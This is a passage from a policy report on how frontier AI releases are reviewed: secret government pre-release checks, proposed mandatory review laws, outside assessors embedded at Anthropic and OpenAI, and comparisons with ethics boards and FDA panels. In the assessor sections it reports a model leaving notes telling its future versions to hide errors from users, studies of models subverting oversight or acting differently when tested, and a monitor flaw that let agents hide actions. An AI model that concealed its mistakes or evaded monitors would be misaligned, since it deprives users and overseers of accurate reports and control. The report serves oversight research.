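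Less is known about this review than about the Anthropic order. Officials sent no public letter and cited no legal power, and the reporting doesn't identify a flaw in the model or the agency that assessed it. OpenAI said it limited the launch because the government asked it to. It called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with officials on a "repeatable process" for later models. Because OpenAI agreed to a request, it had no decision to appeal.

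There was a reasonable case for the delay. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, giving it first to people who defend power grids and banks lets them fix those flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. Anthropic had voluntarily released an earlier Mythos model this way. But getting a powerful model before other customers is worth a lot of money, and De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access and found no published criteria for choosing them.

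OpenAI probably could not have refused. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had declined a similar request and lost its newest models. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. The Center for American Progress concluded that the administration was running a de facto licensing system. It conceded that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. Its main concern was that this administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Without a published finding, nobody can rule out that the dispute influenced the order.

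### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline and declined to reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, though an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

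The known details come from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Several officials share the review, and no single office is in charge.

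Testing a nearly final model makes sense because it reduces doubt about whether later training has changed the result. The vague definitions repeat the problem with GPT-4 Turbo, but here the government decides whether a release needs review and the developer has to guess what it will decide. Sharing the work among several officials also loses the main advantage of OpenAI's arrangement, which is that one person has to answer for the decision.

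The exemption for open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Anybody can download such a model and keep it, so a review could prevent its spread only if it happened before release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the review to these models.

Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. Meanwhile, the White House had turned towards what Trump called corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).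 In September six companies signed a voluntary accord promising outside evaluations, and in October Trump created a task force that must report on AI's risks within 120 days.

### How much has to stay secret

De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that the government should review models with advanced hacking abilities and that some technical details must stay classified. She asks for a published description of the capabilities that trigger a review, a time limit for each review, and written reasons for every outcome. She also wants developers to be able to appeal to another authority, and the government to publish yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. Under her proposal, if the time limit passed, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

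De Mooy has a good precedent in American export rules. For decades, these have included published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret. An equivalent for AI might be a published amount of computing power or a described level of hacking ability. De Mooy would use computing power only to select models for closer review, because extra training that uses little computing power can make a model more dangerous without taking it over the limit.

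Most of her demands would let outsiders check the procedure. A congressional aide could confirm that a decision came within 30 days and that the developer received reasons. These checks would not show whether the NSA had judged the model correctly, but written reasons would let an appeal body or a court assess whether the conclusion followed from the evidence. Her weakest demand is automatic release after a deadline. METR took more than seven weeks to review one section of an Anthropic report, and an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by being slow. Allowing the agency to extend the review once, with reasons, would address much of this problem.

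The Cato Institute reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point, since it thinks drug-style approval would be a bad way to govern AI. But the Food and Drug Administration has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a law that Congress wrote, and Cato argues that an AI regulator set up by Congress would likewise have to publish its reasoning and allow appeals. The informal system has almost none of this. In Cato's view, nobody knows what made Fable and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release or what would have made them safe enough. Cato therefore prefers open licensing to the informal system, although it would rather have a narrow law limited to significant risks.

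A column in Semafor grants that secrecy does not inspire confidence, but argues that the government has no settled test of AI safety to hide. Aviation took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe, and AI is at a much earlier stage. In the column's view, the framework mainly gives the government early knowledge of what new models can do, and officials have good reason to keep it private because it helps with both attack and defence in cyberspace.

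There is good reason to keep the test methods secret, because rivals could learn from a published hacking benchmark what the NSA looks for, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But publishing time limits and outcomes would reveal very little. If no settled test exists, officials who hold back a model are relying on their own judgement, so it is more important that they explain their decisions. The head start also creates a conflict of interest. The NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as defending networks, so it may want a powerful hacking model for itself, whether or not the model would be safe to release.

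The Federation of American Scientists proposes changing who tests the models. At present the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Under the federation's proposal, the Defense Department would have federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. Separately, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, would publish criteria for trusted partners.

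These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. They do depend on the agencies that sponsor them, including those in charge of the benchmark. An assessor at MITRE, for example, would have ties to the Pentagon, though not to OpenAI. Review by these centres would help most with honest technical errors, and much less if senior officials wanted a particular answer. To guard against that pressure, a centre's conclusion would have to reach someone outside the executive branch, such as a congressional committee.

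### Proposals to make review compulsory

Sexton argues that a developer should not be able to release a frontier model until somebody has decided whether it is safe to release. Under one version of the Third Way plan, CAISI would make that decision. Under another, government-licensed private auditors would make it, an idea taken from two bills by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Under one of those bills, the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

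The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the NSA review models instead. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to submit a covered model before its first release and again after a substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment.

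| Proposal | Who judges | What they look for | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way, through CAISI | Government testers | Whether the model is safe to release | CAISI, inside an executive branch that could interfere |
| Third Way, through auditors, as in the FRONTIER Act | Private firms that developers pay | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Serious cyber threats, and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | The NSA, unless the government misses its deadline |

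All three call for a substantive judgement, and none of the descriptions gives a figure for acceptable risk. "Safe to release" is the broadest standard and the hardest to apply, because the reviewer must also decide how much danger the public should accept. The Gottheimer bill sets a narrower task that suits the NSA's expertise better, at least for hacking. It also covers weapons that the June order leaves out. Neither the NSA nor a security auditor is an obvious judge of biology, so both would need to bring in specialists.

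Sexton acknowledges weaknesses in both Third Way options. CAISI might be slow, and a president could pressure it. Auditors who depend on developers' fees might approve whatever their clients submit, and they would find it harder to get classified information. Sexton also notes that the Obernolte and Trahan bills do not require anyone to decide before a release whether to block the model. An auditor could report a danger on time and the release could still go ahead. Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and the clearances to replace the government. That is probably right for hacking, where the government knows things about attackers that no private firm does.

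The Gottheimer bill allows 30 days for a review, with one 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government failed to finish in time. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also means that an understaffed agency could run out of time to review a model properly. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI, several times its present budget. Congress has not agreed on which agency should do the reviews, since an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the work to the Energy Department, according to Roll Call (2026).

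Less has been written about how a developer could challenge a wrong decision. Third Way wants decisions to block a model to be temporary and reversible as far as possible, which helps only if the people who made the mistake are willing to reconsider. The Center for American Progress goes further. It would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure, allow access to the courts and possibly let Congress vote to overrule the restriction. Anthropic took a similar position on the day it lost Fable and Mythos. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a law set out a process "grounded in technical facts".

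## Outside assessors working inside the laboratories

Federal officials publish almost nothing about the models they test, so outsiders depend for information on developers and the organisations that developers invite in. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, those organisations used to arrive after training, shortly before launch. That was too late to watch for a model learning to deceive during training, and they saw little of how it behaved when only employees were using it.

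In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought outside assessors into their laboratories for longer periods. Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, almost the same access as an employee. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Both programmes go back to 12 September. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that on that day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made embedded evaluators the first step in a plan to slow AI development, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also commits its signatories to independent evaluations. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. ITPro reported that OpenAI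 describes its commitment under the Accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could satisfy that wording by commissioning one narrow study, which is less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised.

### METR's access at Anthropic

The six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture.

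A model's architecture can matter for safety, since a model that did less of its reasoning in words would be harder to monitor, but Anthropic worries that assessors may also work for other developers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. The six assessors also keep their work from the rest of METR, including colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

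METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. Even narrow categories can cover a lot of evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study showed.

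Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR has acknowledged gaps in its own expertise on biological weapons, so the public depends on a reviewer with weaker rights on this subject. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

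METR negotiated its terms. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and Anthropic's position seemed to shift only in the following days. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Each company also chooses its own assessors, so an organisation that wants to be invited back has some reason to be agreeable.

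Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also report to a regulator that can give the bank orders, and METR has no such regulator to report to.

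### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, question versions of the model saved at different points in training, and read the monitoring records. thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this study is "less expansive" than the survey METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second study, of OpenAI's monitors, but not on what it will cover.

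Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that only employees use. Transluce and OpenAI hope to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would also learn how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model. That would bring an outsider closer to the release decision than anything in the present agreements. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

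Apollo has published the most about its terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Models and documents | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can see | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records that bear on four agreed claims |
| Staff | Employees may talk to the team as to a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised |
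| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Whatever is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or a trade secret |
| Publication | No veto, narrow redactions | Apollo's own conclusions, with redactions of confidential evidence |
| Saying what is missing | METR can dispute redactions in public | Apollo can explain refusals, redactions and other limits |
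| Power over a release | None | None |

Assessors in both programmes can report their findings but have no vote on whether a model is released. A critical report could lead OpenAI's committee of directors to delay a launch, or Anthropic's trustees to ask for further review. But according to the list of assessments in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

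Timing also limits outside assessors' influence. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a newer model can easily be out before a four-month study ends.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research is looking for subversion, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as attempts by models to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while employees were using them, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

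In reinforcement learning, a model that gets more reward for hiding a mistake than for admitting it will learn to hide mistakes. OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes telling future versions of itself to conceal errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. To see whether training encouraged this, Apollo needs the tasks, the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. Apollo will get these for the relevant runs, including the reasoning where it is available, and can question intermediate versions of the model.

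Tests of a finished model are harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, as Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed. Records of internal use avoid some of this problem, since the model is doing real work. But there Apollo depends on OpenAI's monitors, and an absence of alarms is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected misbehaviour. If Apollo finds that a model can plan subversion without leaving readable traces, the absence of alarms is weak evidence that the model behaved safely in internal use.

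All four claims are also easier to refute than to confirm. One clear case of a model sabotaging its monitor would refute the claim about internal use, but confirming it would require coverage of many models and many months of work.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency". This is the most valuable term in the agreement, because readers who know what is missing can decide how far to discount the result.

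The rule on what employees say is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for a weekend during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the outage. If there are no logs, it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that it declined and explain how this limits the assessment. Readers would then learn that some information was missing, but probably not that the monitor had been down for a weekend.

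This rule is reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But staff are most useful to an assessor when they know something that nobody wrote down, and in those cases OpenAI's confirmation is essential.

### From summaries to underlying records

Access largely determines how closely an assessor can review a decision. For the invented release file, an assessor who sees only the memo and a summary of the tests can carry out a reasonableness review. But the summary may not show that the testers spent 150 of their 200 hours on one technique, or that they stopped recording filter failures after the fourth. The assessor needs the testers' logs to find that out, and also needs access to the model to make a fresh assessment.

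Training records matter for the same reason. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety organisation, gives the example of testing whether a model resists being shut down. A good score means much less if the developer trained the model to do well on that test. TecnoAndroid cites his point that outsiders can establish this only from the training data, so without it they have to defer to the developer.

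Assessors can also get an intermediate level of access. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. This let METR check the report against other evidence, though much of that evidence still came from the company.

Assessors can make little use of records they don't have time to read. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, over three visits, to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had the raw records for a fresh assessment but too few people and days to read them all, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

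By these standards, METR's team at Anthropic could choose from many questions for a fresh assessment, but would have to limit itself to a few. Apollo could make a fresh assessment of the training run it can see in detail, but on anything outside its agreed scope it can at best judge whether OpenAI's account is reasonable.

### Altman's promise and OpenAI's reply

Critics compared the November agreements with Altman's promise of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Transluce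 itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Mother Jones added that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an assessor's team. thezvi welcomed the programme as better than nothing but noted that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The omission is striking because a compliance check is the easiest kind of outside review to arrange, and Anthropic already commissions one about once a year.

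OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for the claims being tested.

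In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Chen said assessors had access to the company's largest training run to date, including its transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused.

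Both descriptions could be accurate. The complete records of one very large run are valuable, and it is sensible to start with that run because new behaviour may well appear there first. But Apollo has also agreed to assess whether models attempted subversion while employees were using them, and those records can't show that. Researchers at Nightingale expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, in which case its right to explain why would matter more than any of its access.

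The critics are right that OpenAI has so far delivered less than Altman promised. Assessors who have no Slack account and are limited to a list of approved staff do not have an employee's access. OpenAI would have a better case if it presented the agreements as a first attempt at something narrower, and it would help to admit the shortfall openly.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare such arrangements. It defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Its four AI Assurance Levels express how much confidence an audit can justify.

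At the first level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper treats this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, auditors must have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level is feasible yet.

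OpenAI's agreements mostly belong at AAL-1. Apollo and METR will see training records that outside testers rarely get, which is a step towards AAL-2, but each agreement covers particular models or tests rather than the whole company. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, because the team can examine incidents and practices and can look things up without asking for a briefing, but it is probably too narrow to qualify. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They allow single audits to specialise, but six people who work mainly on alignment can't cover all of these areas.

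Even giving assessors the same kind of access as employees would not be enough to reach AAL-4, because a manager who wanted to hide a test result could keep it from most employees, and so from the assessors.

The paper also recommends measures that neither developer has fully adopted. It calls for standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. OpenAI has agreed different terms with each organisation, and Anthropic's terms depend on the tier. The paper also says that auditors should choose their own measures and criteria, and that conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. To oversee the auditors, it suggests a nonprofit body with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the paper, so their organisations could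 gain work from its recommendations. The levels are still useful, partly because they make it harder for a company to describe a narrow study as a full audit.

### What assessors have found so far

Apollo has not yet published either of its reports. The best evidence on what embedded work can achieve comes from a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

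The pilot's terms were stricter than those of the later programmes. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, whose company devices never left the building. OpenAI received a full 61-page report. The public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. By the time the summary appeared in October, OpenAI had already expanded the monitoring system it described.

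METR reported in March that one of its employees had spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic and had also found several new vulnerabilities. A small team can apparently find faults in monitoring fairly quickly when it can see how the system works. A company can act on such findings more easily than on a verdict about whether a model is safe, because it can repair a specific fault without settling how much risk is acceptable.

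Assessors have been more cautious in their broader conclusions. In its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, METR mostly agreed that the risk was low but criticised the reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, but each approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. This doesn't establish that the model is safe, since that also depends on how safe the comparison models were.

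### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Assessors also depend on employees willing to speak to them. At the start of October OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that he said nobody told him which messages were at fault, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Associated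 Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to a letter the three published, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke its policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They wrote that the company had never dismissed anybody for raising concerns, forgave good-faith mistakes, and remained committed to outside assessors. They gave no details, saying they generally keep employment matters private. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went further than sharing information with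 an outside firm, which suggests that such sharing was at least part of the complaint.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting the case as a matter of discipline. A company is entitled to stop employees from giving away its secrets, even to a nonprofit with good intentions. But employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. A cautious engineer might well answer only the exact question an assessor asks and leave out a related, awkward fact.

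OpenAI's November rules could make employees more or less willing to speak openly to outside assessors. An employee on the approved list knows that the company has permitted the conversation. But Apollo has to keep a record of formal conversations, and the employee may not want a manager to know who mentioned the monitor that was down for a weekend. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic's rule is easier for employees to follow. They may share anything with METR's team except information in a few named categories, so they don't have to guess what else might get them fired.

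## Research ethics and drug advisory committees: evidence on lay and expert members

The directors and advisers who review AI releases meet in private, and outsiders have seen too few of their decisions to learn whether a lay member ever changes one. Researchers have had better access to two older kinds of committee in the United States. Research ethics committees decide whether scientists may carry out studies on people, and some have let outsiders record their meetings. Drug advisory committees usually meet in public, and their transcripts show what each member said.

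### Who sits on a research ethics committee

Research ethics committees in the United States are officially called institutional review boards, or IRBs, and most large hospitals and universities have at least one. If an IRB rejects a study, the institution's managers can't overrule it. This gives an IRB more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the chief executive can reject.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires each board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with scientific areas and at least one with nonscientific areas. At least one must have no tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services distinguishes scientists from nonscientists by their training, background and occupation.

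Klitzman notes in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* that federal officials have allowed one person to fill both the nonscientific and the unaffiliated seat. A hospital could therefore fill the required seats with four of its own staff and one retired schoolteacher. A nonscientist must normally be present for the board to vote on a study, but the unaffiliated member can be absent.

Some unaffiliated members are scientists rather than lay people. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining a hospital's board to represent the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist. Unaffiliated members can also have other interests. One community member whom Klitzman interviewed had been the board's administrator and then its chair, and by then managed the office of a research company whose studies the same board reviewed. An AI company that wanted independent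 members would need a rule against ties to itself and to its customers, suppliers and rivals.

### What the board has to decide

The federal rules list eight conditions for approving a study. Most of them require substantive judgement.

| Condition | Kind of question |
|---|---|
| The design is sound and exposes people to no unnecessary risk | Substantive |
| The risks are reasonable given the expected benefits | Substantive, and whether the risk is acceptable |
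| The choice of participants is fair | Substantive |
| Participants will give informed consent | Procedural for the items the form must contain, substantive for whether people will understand it |
| Researchers will document that consent | Procedural |
| Researchers will monitor the data for safety, where appropriate | Procedural for whether a plan exists, substantive for whether it is adequate |
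| Researchers will protect privacy and confidentiality | Mostly substantive |
| Vulnerable people get extra safeguards | Mostly substantive |

In *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making*, Lidz, Candilis and colleagues (2009) set out to record one meeting of each of 20 boards at large medical institutions. Their early findings suggest that the boards' staff did highly organised work that followed rules, while members concentrated on substance in discussions with little structure.

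The recordings eventually covered reviews of 104 studies. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises the results. The boards asked in 88% of cases for changes to the consent form, which explains the study to potential participants. They were less consistent about risk. In 21% of reviews of studies that posed more than minimal risk, they did not discuss how to reduce it. They did not compare the risks with the benefits in half of the reviews, although approval requires this comparison.

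A board that did not discuss the risks may still have considered them, since a member who found them plainly acceptable while reading the file may have had no reason to mention them. But someone reading the minutes could not tell whether the board was satisfied about the risks or had forgotten to ask. The boards seem to have spent less time on the wording of consent forms than the researchers expected, so the 88% may consist largely of quick corrections. About half of the boards that the researchers approached refused to take part, and those that agreed may have been more confident.

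Deference was common even among the experts. One medically trained reviewer told the researchers that if the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded a study, the doctors on the board mostly accepted the science because "a lot of really good minds have already looked at this". Deferring saves time, and the earlier reviewers were probably good, but if they had expected the ethics board to catch any remaining problems, both groups could have missed the same one. An AI company's directors face a similar temptation to defer when staff and outside testers have already approved a model.

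### What lay members contribute

Most members of an ethics board say little about most studies. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues studied board meetings at eight leading medical centres and found that the chair and the primary reviewers, whom the board assigns to read a study closely, contributed substantially. Other members contributed so little that smaller boards might work as well.

For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 meetings that community members attended, and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Community members were seldom primary reviewers and felt hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles, but more likely to raise confidentiality. They played a markedly greater part when they had no assigned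 role, often commenting on what the consent form told participants. The researchers concluded that community members provided a nonscientific view more than they represented a community.

This pattern makes sense because a consent form has to be clear to people without scientific training, and lay members are better placed than doctors to judge whether it is. One chair told Klitzman that the doctors on the board couldn't read the form as a patient would because they knew what all the words meant. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* surveyed 28 nonscientists, of whom 89% responded. Nearly three-quarters of respondents considered reviewing the consent form their main duty.

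Lay members depend on their colleagues for scientific questions. One reviewer in the Lidz project looked up drugs on the internet and relied on the board's cancer specialist for the rest. Asking a specialist can work well, but some lay members find it hard to ask. Klitzman cites a survey of 32 nonscientific and unaffiliated members in which 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, and 78% wanted more education. Nearly 72% held advanced degrees, so general education evidently did not solve the problem.

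It is less clear whether lay members change decisions. Some of Klitzman's interviewees said that lay members' input had proved very important, and one board gave extra weight to community members' opinions when deciding whether to postpone a study. But most of his 46 interviewees were chairs and administrators, and only one of the seven ordinary members he interviewed was a nonscientist. His study is better evidence of how boards use lay members than of what those members achieve. HHS's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure whether a board protects people, so nobody can say whether boards with more active lay members make research safer.

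### Different boards, same study

Ethics boards can disagree widely about the same study. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) submitted one low-risk primary care study for review at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a fast review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The sites were all applying the same federal rules, but they disagreed, mostly about how closely to review the study.

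Boards also differ in how they reach decisions. In an older survey published by the National Academies, half of the boards assigned studies to individual members for close reading, and half let researchers appeal. Two-thirds accepted a majority vote, while a quarter required everybody to agree, which allowed a single member to block a study.

Nobody has run a comparable test on AI companies, but it would be worth doing. An evaluator could send the invented release file, with its 31 completed tasks and four filter failures, to reviewers at several companies and compare their answers. If one company approved the model and another refused it, the public would learn that the outcome depends heavily on who reviews the model.

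### Outside experts who advise the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. In difficult cases it may ask an advisory committee of outsiders for an opinion. Most voting members are doctors, statisticians or other scientists. On drug committees, consumer and patient representatives can also vote, but the industry representative normally can't.

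The company and the FDA each prepare a briefing and present their case to the committee. Members question both sides, discuss the evidence and vote on questions that the FDA has written, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency then decides, and it can reject the advice. Its own scientists have already examined the application, so the vote is a second opinion. OpenAI's chief executive has no comparable technical staff separate from the people giving the advice.

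Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the agency's action had matched the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases they could compare (88%).

For new drugs, the direction of the disagreements depends on when one counts them.

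| | One year after the vote | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

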